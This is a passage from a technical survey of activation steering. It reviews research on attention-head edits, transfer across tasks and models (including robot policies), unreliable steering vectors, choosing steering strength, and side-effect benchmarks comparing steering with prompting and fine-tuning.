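*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined this question for heads that help a model choose between a fact learned in training and a false statement in the prompt. A typical prompt begins "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian." It then repeats the sentence without the last word, which the model has to fill in. GPT-2 gave the true answer to only 412 of 10,000 such prompts.

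Earlier researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2 that favour the true answer. Campregher and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the false answer by 10, which raised the number of true answers to 5,274. These heads lower the score of the word they attend to, so the extra attention made the false answer less likely. Changing random heads in the same layers had no comparable effect.

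The edit worked with new wording. Campregher and colleagues tried nine combinations of sentence structures, and multiplying the attention by 5 produced more true answers in all of them. But when they replaced the false statement in the prompt with the true one, the same edit made GPT-2 less likely to repeat it. The share of true answers fell below 90% with a factor of 5 and below 70% with a factor of 10. The heads seem to suppress copying whether or not the statement is true. A developer who strengthened them to make a model more factual could make it worse at using correct information from a document.

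Campregher and colleagues also sorted the prompts by the kind of answer required, such as a location, a language or an organisation. In GPT-2, the most influential heads varied in strength across these kinds, but each consistently favoured either the true answer or the false one. In the larger model Pythia 6.9B, some heads had a strong effect for one kind of answer and almost none for another, and two heads switched between favouring the true answer and the false one. One of these, in layer 24, favoured the false answer for locations and the true answer for languages. Its average effect over all the prompts was close to zero, so a search that used only the average would have missed it.

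These measurements show what each head contributed, but Campregher and colleagues didn't test edits separately for each kind of answer. The two models also come from different families, so size may not be why Pythia's heads looked more specialised.

Other heads attend to nearly the same positions whatever the text. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (Li, Tai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each head's attention weights varied between inputs. Halfway through training a small model, the researchers took the quarter of its heads that varied least and fixed their attention weights at their average values. Perplexity rose by 0.77%, and choosing heads at random nearly doubled the loss. Of the 36 heads that qualified a quarter of the way through training, 30 or 31 still qualified at the halfway point.

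This method was meant to make training cheaper, and the experiments didn't involve steering. A head with fixed attention weights still copies different content from each input, so its effect on behaviour can vary. The steadiest heads were concentrated in the earlier layers and spread their attention widely. The heads that drive a model's style or the length of its reasoning tend to be in later layers, so the steadiest heads may not be the ones a developer would want to steer.

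### New tasks for language models

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested vectors for writing preferences on different tasks. Some traits didn't come through well with any form of vector steering. For the others, how well a vector worked on a new task depended on how naturally the trait fit that task. For example, a vector for humour would presumably work better on a blog post than on a summary of a contract.

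The same paper warns about using vectors to detect traits, for instance to find training examples that might make a model sycophantic. Detection may work on data similar to the examples used to create the vector, but it is unreliable on data from other tasks.

The best layer and steering strength can also differ between tasks. *CogBias* (2026) used steering to reduce several families of cognitive bias by 26% to 32%. Biases in judgement and information processing needed strong steering in early layers, while social and response biases needed only weak steering in middle layers. Even when a method works on two tasks, a developer may have to search for the best settings for each.

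### Robots that share ways of failing

The best evidence for transfer between tasks comes from robots. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot arm. In many of these models, one network interprets the scene and another, called the action expert, produces the movements.

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, steered the action expert away from patterns linked to failure. They recorded its activations during 15 attempts at a task and separated the successes from the failures. For each group, COAST measures the variance λ of the activations along each direction, then converts it to a weight between 0 and 1:

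weight = λ / (λ + k)

Here k is a constant, and directions with a large variance get a weight close to 1. If both groups vary along the same directions, COAST combines the success weight s and the failure weight f as follows:

c = 1 / (1/s + 1/(1 − f) − 1)

The model then multiplies the activation along each direction by 1 − β + βc, where β is the steering strength. (The full method uses matrices, because the two groups usually vary along different directions.) With k = 1 and β = 0.3, three hypothetical directions give:

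| Variance in successes | Variance in failures | s | f | c | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.73 |

The edit shrinks every direction, especially those active in failures. On ten simulated household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, it raised the average success rate of the model π0.5 from 43% to 80% when each task had its own edit. Contrastive activation addition raised it by only 4 points.

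Miao and colleagues applied the edit from one task to another. It tended to help more when the failures of the first task varied along directions that also appeared in the failures of the second. This makes sense, since removing the activity behind a failed grasp in one task should help in another task where the robot fails in the same way. The correlation between the overlap in directions and the gain was 0.30 on LIBERO and 0.49 on RoboCasa, a set of more varied kitchen tasks, so the overlap accounts for about 9% and 24% of the variation in gains.

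Overlap between two tasks' successes did not predict the gains, and Miao and colleagues conclude that only shared failures matter. But they also found that activations from successful attempts clustered in much the same way for every task. If the overlap between successes hardly varies, it can't predict which pairs of tasks an edit will transfer between, even if transfer depends on it.

The size of the gains is hard to judge. In the main results, π0.5 succeeded 60% of the time without steering on a task involving cream cheese and butter. The best borrowed edit reportedly added 80 percentage points, which would bring the success rate to 140%. The transfer tests must have used a lower baseline, so they can't show that a borrowed edit works better than the task's own edit. The published table also includes only the two best borrowed edits for each task. For setting up a coffee mug, the best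 one made no difference, and the second best lowered the success rate by 20 points.

### Slowing a robot down in unfamiliar tasks

Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026), in *DiMaS*, tried to control how a robot moves. To slow it down, they collected activations from its fastest and slowest movements. They then matched the fast activations with slow ones so that the total squared distance between partners was as small as possible, a technique known as optimal transport. At run time, DiMaS finds the stored fast activation P(h) that is closest to the current activation h, looks up its slow partner T(P(h)), and moves h part of the way there:

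h ← (1 − α)h + αT(P(h))

A linear probe serves as a gate, so activations that already look slow stay unchanged. In most experiments α was 0.5.

Matching can do better than a fixed vector when the two groups of activations have different shapes. Suppose the fast activations are 0 and 2, and the slow ones are 5 and 5.5. The difference between the means is 4.25, and adding it to the fast activations gives 4.25 and 6.25, both outside the slow range. Matching sends 0 to 5 and 2 to 5.5. In the robot models, fixed vectors controlled speed unreliably, although a probe could distinguish fast from slow activations almost perfectly in parts of the action expert.

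Khayatan and colleagues tested DiMaS on two models, π0.5 and the smaller SmolVLA, with three LIBERO suites of ten tasks each. They made the test tasks less and less like the tasks used to build the edit:

| Built from | Tested on |
|---|---|
| One task | New starting positions in that task |
| All the tasks in a suite | New starting positions in those tasks |
| Some of the tasks in a suite | The other tasks in that suite |
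| One suite | A different suite |

DiMaS slowed the robot in every case. The change was statistically significant at the 1% level in all but two cases, both on LIBERO-Goal. LIBERO-Goal was the most varied suite, with tasks such as pushing objects and operating a stove, while the other two contained only pick-and-place tasks. For π0.5, transfer from another suite to LIBERO-Goal had a p-value of 0.032, so the evidence for the hardest test is weaker. Building the edit from many tasks gave more consistent results than building it from one. The p-values indicate only that the speed probably changed; they don't measure how much of the original effect remained.

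### Why language may be harder

The robot tasks have more in common than most writing tasks do. Within each benchmark, the robot works in one simulator and repeats a few kinds of movement. Speed means the same thing in every task, and a program can calculate it from the robot's movements. Honesty and formality take different forms in a medical answer and a short story, and researchers often need another language model to judge them.

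A robot also receives new camera images as it works, so it can correct a small error that steering causes, whereas a language model has to continue from the words it has already written. Miao and colleagues also used partly trained models on LIBERO, because fully trained ones failed too rarely to provide examples of failure. Some of COAST's benefit there may come from making up for unfinished training.

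The methods may still be useful for language models. A developer could build an edit from several tasks instead of one, and could compare how the model fails on two tasks before using one task's edit on the other. Researchers would need to test on language models whether similar failures predict that an edit will transfer.

### New models from the same recipe

Tan and colleagues applied their method separately to Llama and Qwen and found that largely the same behaviours were easy to steer in both, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. A check on two more models, with 2 billion and 70 billion parameters, gave similar results.

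A broader study, *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), found much less consistency between models. It tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It tested function vectors, which combine the average outputs of chosen heads, on 11 tasks such as finding opposites, naming capitals and translating words. It also tested task vectors, which are activations recorded at one layer after a prompt with five examples. A task vector then replaces the activation at the same layer when the prompt has no examples.

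Both methods are meant to match the accuracy the model reaches with examples in the prompt. The table shows how many model-task combinations recovered at least a given share of that accuracy.

| | Half | Three-quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, usual settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

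The results in the last two rows are optimistic because Da Silva and colleagues chose the best settings separately for each combination. Even with these settings, function vectors recovered 90% of the accuracy in only about half the cases.

These results also suggest that a few heads are not always enough. Todd and colleagues used ten heads in GPT-J, but in Mistral 7B v0.3 the vector for naming capitals had little effect until it included 128 heads. It kept improving up to 512 heads, half of the model's total. Translation from English into other languages also generally needed more heads than the other tasks.

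Da Silva and colleagues obtained similar results with DoLa, a method that compares a model's word probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier one to favour factual answers. On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26% to 32%. Of the nine other models, only Pythia improved on this measure, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%. DoLa relies on facts emerging gradually over the layers, but Da Silva and colleagues found that right and wrong answers became more likely at the same layer in the models they examined. They found no clear pattern in DoLa's results across model sizes, designs or training stages.

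These findings don't directly contradict those of Tan and colleagues, who studied a different method and compared how easily different behaviours could be steered. The more recent *Genesis Steering* (2026) does qualify the claim about datasets. It selected examples that were probably in the training data of the model Tülu 3 8B. Vectors built from these examples steered Tülu better than vectors built from random ones, but the same selection did worse than random examples in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The best examples for building a vector can therefore depend on the model's training data.

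### When training changes what a direction does

Even closely related models can respond differently to steering. In a 2026 ICML workshop paper, *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the DeepSeek-R1 distilled model of the same size and design. They wrote 470 questions meant to prompt 11 kinds of biased thinking, such as the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

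They used the direction of a linear probe as a fixed steering vector on the three kinds of question where the bias was strongest. In Llama, raising the strength from −5 to +5 steadily reduced the share of biased answers from 69% to 31%, and none of the answers became incoherent. In the distilled model, they tried four layers, including the one where the probe worked best. The share of biased answers varied by a few points, with no consistent relationship to the strength.

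The distilled model gave fewer biased answers than Llama overall (25.5% compared with 33.2%), but it gave many on some kinds of question. Although a probe could still read the distinction from its activations, the readable direction didn't provide reliable control, as with speed in the robot models.

Liu and Sreedhar claim only that a fixed vector that works in Llama can fail to give comparable control in the related distilled model. They used vectors of a standard length, so the steering may have been too weak for the distilled model, and they don't rule out better-calibrated dynamic steering, edits to several layers or non-linear methods. They also found that the bias was easier to read at some points in the chain of thought than at others. Constant steering might therefore suit one part of the reasoning and not another, but they don't treat this as evidence of what caused the failure.

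| Study | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Questions about the same behaviour | On several datasets, almost half the inputs moved the wrong way |
| Tan and colleagues | Instructions in the prompt | The same behaviours stayed easy to steer, but the average effect was weaker |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Cue or dataset | The effect depended mainly on where they applied the vector |
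| Campregher and colleagues | Truth of the statement, kind of answer | The edit also suppressed true statements, and two heads in Pythia changed sides |
| *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* | Writing task | Transfer depended on how natural the trait was in the new task |
| Miao and colleagues | Robot task | Gains were larger when the tasks shared patterns of failure |
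| Khayatan and colleagues | Robot task or suite | The robot still slowed down, with the weakest evidence on the most varied suite |
| Da Silva and colleagues | Model, with a new vector for each | Function vectors recovered 90% of the target accuracy in 52% of cases at best |
| *Genesis Steering* | Model, with the same examples | Examples that worked well in Tülu did worse than random ones in Llama |
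| Liu and Sreedhar | Reasoning-distilled relative | Steady control in Llama, but none in the distilled model |

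## Why does the same edit help some inputs and harm others?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a steering vector can move one answer the right way and a similar one the wrong way. The examples used to build the vector may point in different directions, adding a single vector may be too simple an edit, the steering strength may be wrong for some inputs, or other parts of the model may compensate for the change. More than one of these can explain the same failure.

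### When the examples disagree

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the examples used to build a steering vector cause its uneven effects. They applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 of the multiple-choice datasets on which Tan and colleagues had found uneven results. For each behaviour, they built a vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions.

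Braun and colleagues first checked whether better prompts would help. The standard method ends each question with an answer letter. They also tried starting with an instruction for or against the behaviour, and starting with five worked examples of the behaviour or its opposite. They used the letter, the instruction and the examples singly, in pairs and all together, which gave seven prompt types.

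Steering vectors built from each of the seven prompt types moved the average answer in the intended direction, and no type was clearly best. But with each type, the answers to between 29% and 43% of the test questions moved the wrong way, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between prompt types from 0.07 to 0.86.

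Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that behaviours that were easy to steer with one prompt type were usually easy to steer with the others, but results on individual questions agreed much less. For some pairs of prompt types, one vector even tended to do well on questions where the other did badly. A question that moves the wrong way with one vector may therefore respond well to another.

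Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would steer reliably. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference, h⁺ − h⁻, and the steering vector. The other is how well the two groups of activations separate along the vector:

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(variance⁺ + variance⁻))

If both groups form bell curves of equal width, about 2% of the examples fall on the wrong side of the midpoint when d′ is 4, and about 31% do when d′ is 1. Higher values of both measures went with larger average effects and fewer questions moving the wrong way, with statistically significant rank correlations.

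The thesis also divided the typical length of a pair's difference by the length of the steering vector. This ratio is about 1 if all the differences point the same way, and it grows as they cancel one another out. It was near 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least. If all the differences have the same length, the ratio is 1 divided by the average cosine similarity, so these ratios correspond to similarities of about 0.5 and below 0.25, and even the most steerable behaviours were far from having one shared direction.

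In a hypothetical example, each activation has two numbers, and the differences within five pairs of activations are (5, 0), (3, 4), (3, −4), (−3, 4) and (−3, −4). Each difference has length 5, but their average, the steering vector, is (1, 0), which has length 1. Five new questions need these same five changes, so each activation starts at a distance of 5 from its target. The table shows the distance after steering.

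| Change needed | Cosine with the vector | α = 1 | α = 3 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| (3, 4) or (3, −4) | 0.6 | 4.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| (−3, 4) or (−3, −4) | −0.6 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 8.9 |

The vector suits only one question. It brings two others slightly closer to their targets and pushes the last two further away, and a higher strength pushes those two further still. If the differences had been (4, 3) and (4, −3), the vector would have been (4, 0), and α = 1 would have cut both distances from 5 to 3.

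The thesis presents these relationships as correlations, and its results on prompts suggest that low agreement isn't the root cause of unreliable steering. Adding instructions or worked examples made the pairs agree much more, but steering became no more reliable. This is probably because the same instruction adds a similar difference to every pair, which raises agreement even if the model has no consistent direction for the behaviour. The test questions used the standard format, which may also have put the vectors from these prompts at a disadvantage. Agreement is useful for comparing behaviours under one type of prompt, but a developer can't fix an unreliable vector just by raising agreement.

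### A straight line through a curved space

The thesis argues that one added vector is often too simple to turn the unwanted behaviour into the wanted one. For example, models arrange the days of the week in a ring. Suppose someone tries to find a vector for "one day later" by subtracting each day's activation from the next day's and averaging the seven differences. Each difference points in a different direction, and together they lead back to the starting day, so their average is zero even though the model represents the order of the days.

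In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an edit doesn't follow such a ring. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, fitted a curve through the average activation for each answer, and moved the activation from one answer to another. When they followed the curve, the model's most likely answer passed through the days in order. When they moved in a straight line, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle of the path unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. On a perfectly round ring, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is only about a fifth of the way out from the centre, where no day is much closer than the others.

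How much the curve matters depends on the concept. Wurgaft and colleagues correlated distances between activations with distances between the model's output probabilities. For weekdays, the correlation was 0.99 when they measured activation distance along the curve and 0.89 when they measured it in a straight line. For people's ages, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.36, respectively.

Behaviours such as flattery and power-seeking have no known order, unlike days and ages. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for curvature in behaviours of this kind. They trained networks to estimate the surface on which the activations lie, then divided the distance between two activations along that surface by the straight-line distance. The ratio would be near 1 in a flat space, but it was often well above 1, and it differed between corrigibility and power-seeking. The estimate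 also lengthens paths through regions with few examples, so sparse data may account for some of these results.

One steering method maps activations into a space where curved paths become straight, adds a vector there, and maps the result back. It generally did better than straight-line steering on two small models. On artificial data with adjustable curvature, its advantage grew as the curvature increased.

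If inputs need different changes, dynamic steering should help, and the table above shows how much. A gate could prevent the harm to the last two questions by not steering them, but it couldn't improve the answers, because those questions need a push in another direction. GAPS can change the direction a little by switching off single dimensions, while a cap changes only the size of the push.

*Learning to Steer* (2025) computes a separate vector for each input to a model that reads images and text. It contrasts two prompts written for that input, one for the desired behaviour and one for the undesired. These prompts aren't available when the model is in use, so the method learns to predict the vector from the input. But with limited training data, more flexible edits can fit incidental details of the examples and then fail on new ones. The thesis weighs this risk against the crudeness of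 a single vector.

### Too weak for one input, too strong for another

A steering vector with the right direction also needs the right strength. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved for a simplified model that, as the strength α rises, most words become more likely up to a peak and then less likely. They saw the same pattern in real language models.

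To see why, suppose that after some prompt a model gives the words "fine", "happy" and "ecstatic" scores of 4, 2 and 0, and that each unit of a joy vector adds 0, 1 and 2 to those scores, respectively.

| Strength | "fine" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| α = 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| α = 4 | 2% | 12% | 87% |

The probability of "happy" peaks at α = 2, then falls as "ecstatic" becomes more likely. If another prompt started with the scores 8, 4 and 0, the peak would come at α = 4. A strength of 4 would therefore be ideal for the second prompt but too much for the first.

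At extreme strengths, the prompt stops affecting the output. In the toy model of flattery, with v = (2, −0.5), a strength of 100 moves the activation (1, 3) to (201, −47) and (4, 1) to (204, −49). After the model rescales these activations, its later layers receive nearly the same input for two very different prompts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the output of a real transformer also ends up depending only on the steering vector.

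Text usually breaks down well before that point. The common explanation is that training exposes the later layers only to a limited range of activations, and a large edit produces activations outside that range. The model in *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that ability declines as the edit moves activations further from their usual range, so it doesn't independently confirm the explanation.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the useful range of steering strengths. The researchers generated 1.4 million steered answers from three models of up to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many strengths. A judge model labelled each answer as too weakly steered, successful or too strongly steered. For example, steering too strongly with an emoji vector could turn an explanation of machine learning into a string of emojis.

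As the strength rose, steering succeeded more often, then less often. For some concepts, the answers went from too weak to too strong within a narrow range of strengths, while for others a wide range worked. The prompt also mattered, but less than the concept. The wrong strength therefore better explains why one setting fails across behaviours than why a vector fails on some questions about a single behaviour. The thesis supports this conclusion, since it found that the lengths of the pair differences varied about as much, relative to their average, in reliable datasets as in unreliable ones.

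Some inputs may have no steering strength that works. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of the prompts resisted steering at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the answer scores, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

### When later layers make up the difference

Removing an attention head can also have uneven effects because other parts of the model may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer made up for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might train it to work with parts missing.

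*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for single heads in Pythia 1B, using a million tokens of text. It compared a head's direct contribution to a word's score with the change in that score when the head's normal output was replaced. If a head contributes 2 points directly but the score falls by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up 1.5 points. Many heads in later layers showed this repair, even on the 2% of tokens where their direct contribution was greatest. The repair was incomplete, so removing a head usually still had a small effect.

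If the amount of repair varies between inputs, removing the same head could harm one answer and leave another almost unchanged. This would fit the earlier finding that models often have several sets of heads that can do the same job. But both studies removed parts of a model and don't show that later layers also counteract an added steering vector, so self-repair is a weaker explanation for why steering fails than for why ablation does.

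### Predicting failure before it happens

Of these explanations, geometry offers the clearest predictions before anyone steers the model. A developer can calculate directional agreement and d′ from the training pairs alone. However, the evidence comes from one model and multiple-choice questions. The measures also predict only which behaviours will be unreliable to steer, not which inputs the edit will harm.

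In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested a different check on five models. It applies the model's last matrix, which produces the word scores, to the activations at every earlier layer and measures how often the right word scores highest. Steering should work where this share is high, because the model can already convert the activations there into the right word.

Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the highest share at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. A high correlation was easier to get because some concepts scored near zero and couldn't be steered. Among concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the five models but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three.

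The check also helped to choose the layer. In Gemma 2 2B, steering from London towards Paris at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at the middle layer did nothing. An ordinary probe would not have helped, because it was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. The check failed for gender, where the score was high but the model already gave "she" a probability of about 40%, which left less room for improvement. Billa mainly tested single-word answers, so the check may work less well for a trait that unfolds over a paragraph.

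Predicting the right strength has proved harder. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) studied directions found by sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features. They measured how strongly they had to push along each direction to raise a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Directions with many close neighbours tended to need less strength, perhaps because a push along one also activates the others. The rank correlation reached −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B but was only about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. The closeness of neighbours could partly rank the directions by the strength they needed, but it couldn't predict that strength.

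Fan and colleagues predicted whether steering would work on individual prompts, but only after steering had begun. They let the steered model write up to six tokens, ran the same tokens through the unsteered model, and trained a classifier on the differences between the two sets of activations. With difference-in-means vectors, the classifier scored about 0.8 out of 1 for familiar concepts and 0.7 for new ones. It caught 87% to 93% of the answers that would be steered too strongly, but it misclassified 20% to 37% of the successful ones as steered too weakly.

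These predictions were still good enough to find a working strength with much less computation. Fan and colleagues used the classifier to rank the possible strengths for each prompt, then generated full answers at up to 20 of those strengths. This found a working strength about 98% as often as trying every strength, while generating about 11% as many tokens.

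## What are the side effects, and do prompts or training do better?

An edit with the right direction and strength can still unintentionally change other behaviours. A fair test therefore has to measure more than the target behaviour and compare the edit with simpler alternatives, such as writing a better prompt or fine-tuning the model.

### What a fair test measures

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) calls an edit specific if it changes only its target, and distinguishes three kinds of specificity. An edit has general specificity if the model stays fluent and keeps unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic. It has control specificity if it doesn't change closely related behaviours that should stay fixed. It has robustness specificity if those behaviours also stay fixed when the input is unusual or hostile.

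In one experiment, researchers steered models to trust a text supplied with a question over their own memory, which matters for systems that answer from documents. One question was who won the 1994 NCAA basketball championship, which Arkansas actually won.

| What the test measures | Text supplied with the question | Answer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | "Duke won in 1994" | Duke |
| Control specificity | None | Arkansas |
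| Robustness specificity | "Kentucky won in 1996" | Arkansas |

They tested five ways of building the edit on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The next table shows the share of correct answers before and after steering with a difference-in-means vector.

| Text supplied | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the model's memory | 35 → 52% | 55 → 80% | 52 → 62% | 55 → 69% |
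| None | 49 → 48% | 42 → 40% | 32 → 27% | 18 → 20% |
| Distracting | 46 → 25% | 25 → 4% | 22 → 4% | 14 → 1% |

Three of the models lost nearly all their correct answers in the third row, although the edit looks safe in the first two. The other four methods showed the same pattern, with losses of 10 to 25 percentage points on distracting texts. General ability mostly did not decline. The main exception was a vector trained directly on example answers, which cut Llama 8B's MMLU score from 55% to 28%.

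The way Goyal and Daumé built the edits helps explain the result. The training examples included questions without any text, paired with the remembered answer, so that the edits could leave that case unchanged, but none included distracting text. The researchers also chose the steering strength to balance the first two rows of the table, without considering the third. The edits may simply have made the models use whatever text was present.

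Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier steering papers and found that none had tested this kind of robustness. They also found that edits can pass ordinary checks and still weaken a model's resistance to misuse.

### One strength for every test

Researchers can also make steering look more reliable than it is by choosing a new strength for each test. A developer who releases a steered model usually has to choose one strength in advance. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore choose one strength using separate calibration questions and keep it fixed. To pass, a method must then control the target behaviour, preserve general ability, and keep working when the prompt changes.

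Steering did not always improve accuracy. On multiple-choice questions about hallucination, Llama 2 7B Chat scored 58% without steering. Inference-time intervention raised this to 88% and contrastive activation addition raised it to 84%, but a vector along the direction of greatest variation lowered it to 28%. Contrastive activation addition did not change the 13B model's accuracy. All the scores are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 questions per test, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

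Changing the prompt also weakened contrastive activation addition, a method that had passed. On a separate 0-to-1 measure of control, the method raised the 7B model's score from 0.59 to 0.78, but the steered score fell to 0.67 when Ding and colleagues changed the role described in the prompt. If the unsteered score stayed at 0.59 under the new prompt, more than half of the gain disappeared.

### Steering one behaviour and measuring the others

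Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for side effects across a much wider range of behaviours. They first released this benchmark in 2025 under the name SteeringControl. It uses 18 datasets to cover nine areas:

- refusal of harmful requests
- explicit bias, such as agreeing with a toxic statement about a group
- implicit bias, such as relying on a stereotype to answer a question
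- hallucinations that contradict a supplied text
- hallucinations that add unsupported facts
- social behaviours, including sycophancy and prolonging a conversation unnecessarily
- reasoning
- honesty and common misconceptions
- moral judgement and political views

Siu and colleagues steered the first five areas one at a time and measured the effects on all nine. The main tests used Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Three of the five steering methods, contrastive activation addition (CAA), PCA and LAT, add a direction to the activations. PCA uses the direction of greatest variation, and LAT adds a direction at each of several layers. Of the other two, DIM removes a direction completely, and ACE resets it to a typical level.

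Two formulas summarise the results. Each compares a dataset's score y, between 0 and 1, with its score after steering:

effectiveness = average of (y_steered − y) / (1 − y), over the target datasets

entanglement = √(average of (y_steered − y)²), over all the other datasets

If steering raises the target score from 0.6 to 0.8, it closes half of the gap to a perfect score, so its effectiveness is 0.5. Suppose the scores on four other datasets change by +0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0. Entanglement is the root mean square of these changes, about 0.07, so increases and decreases don't cancel out. Improvements also count as side effects, so high entanglement shows that a model changed in unintended ways, but not that it got worse.

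Dividing effectiveness by entanglement gives a rough measure of how much benefit each method delivers for its side effects. For steering against hallucination, the ratios were:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| CAA | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| DIM | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| LAT | −0.31 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| PCA | −0.79 | 1.76 | 0.58 |

A negative ratio means steering made hallucination worse, as four of the five methods did in Gemma. PCA was the best method for Llama and the second worst for Gemma. The results also depended on the behaviour. LAT had ratios above 7 for steering against bias in Gemma and Qwen, although every method closed less than 20% of the gap in that area. An edit can therefore have a high ratio even if it has little effect on the target behaviour or anything else.

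Siu and colleagues conclude that success depends on the combination of method, model and behaviour. A developer can't assume that a method with good average results will suit a new model.

### Side effects that exams miss

In *SteeringSafety*, the largest side effects were on social behaviours and moral or political judgement, which changed by more than 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left by up to 28% and Llama's to the right by up to 25%.

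Many steering papers check for damage with exams such as MMLU, which mostly cover the abilities that changed least here. The capability tests for activation capping were broader and included emotional intelligence, but they didn't measure political views either.

Siu and colleagues tested two ways to reduce side effects. The first, their standard setting, rejected any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, steering against hallucination worked better, but entanglement often more than doubled. The second replaced the filter with a gate like the one in CAST. For hallucination, the gate usually gave the best results and added few side effects. It worked less well for bias, because the questions about bias resembled the ordinary prompts used to calibrate it, and the gate opened too often.

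Siu and colleagues suggest that these side effects may occur because models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for unrelated concepts overlap. Their experiments don't test this hypothesis. Steering a few heads kept text more coherent in the persona experiments, but *SteeringSafety* can't show whether it also reduces these side effects, because its five methods all edit whole layers.

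### Prompting and fine-tuning set a high bar

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The goal was to make two Gemma 2 models include each concept in their answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

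For prompting, another language model wrote a steering prompt for each concept. For steering, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths using half the test instructions, then scored it on the other half. The table gives the average scores, with the steering methods applied at layer 20.

| Method | What it changes | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Input text | 0.73 | 1.08 |
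| LoReFT | Activations, through a trained adapter | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 0.71 | Not tested |
| LoRA | Some weights, through a trained adapter | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, through one trained vector | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Difference in means | Activations, through a fixed vector | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, along a feature's direction | 0.15 | 0.19 |

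Prompting scored highest on both models, with a much larger lead on the 9B model, which presumably follows instructions better. The standard steering vector scored less than a third as high. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, came much closer to prompting. They tested full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts, so its score is less certain than the others.

The test suits prompting in one respect, because a prompt can state the concept. Goyal and Daumé also object that the model has to mention the concept even when it is irrelevant to the question. This makes it hard to say what the edit should have left unchanged.

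The low score for sparse autoencoders may partly reflect inaccurate feature descriptions. These descriptions are written automatically, and steering along a feature fails if its description is wrong. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled examples to select and describe the features, and came close to LoRA's score on *AxBench*. But LoRA scored well below prompting on the 9B model.

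### Broad goals and exact wording

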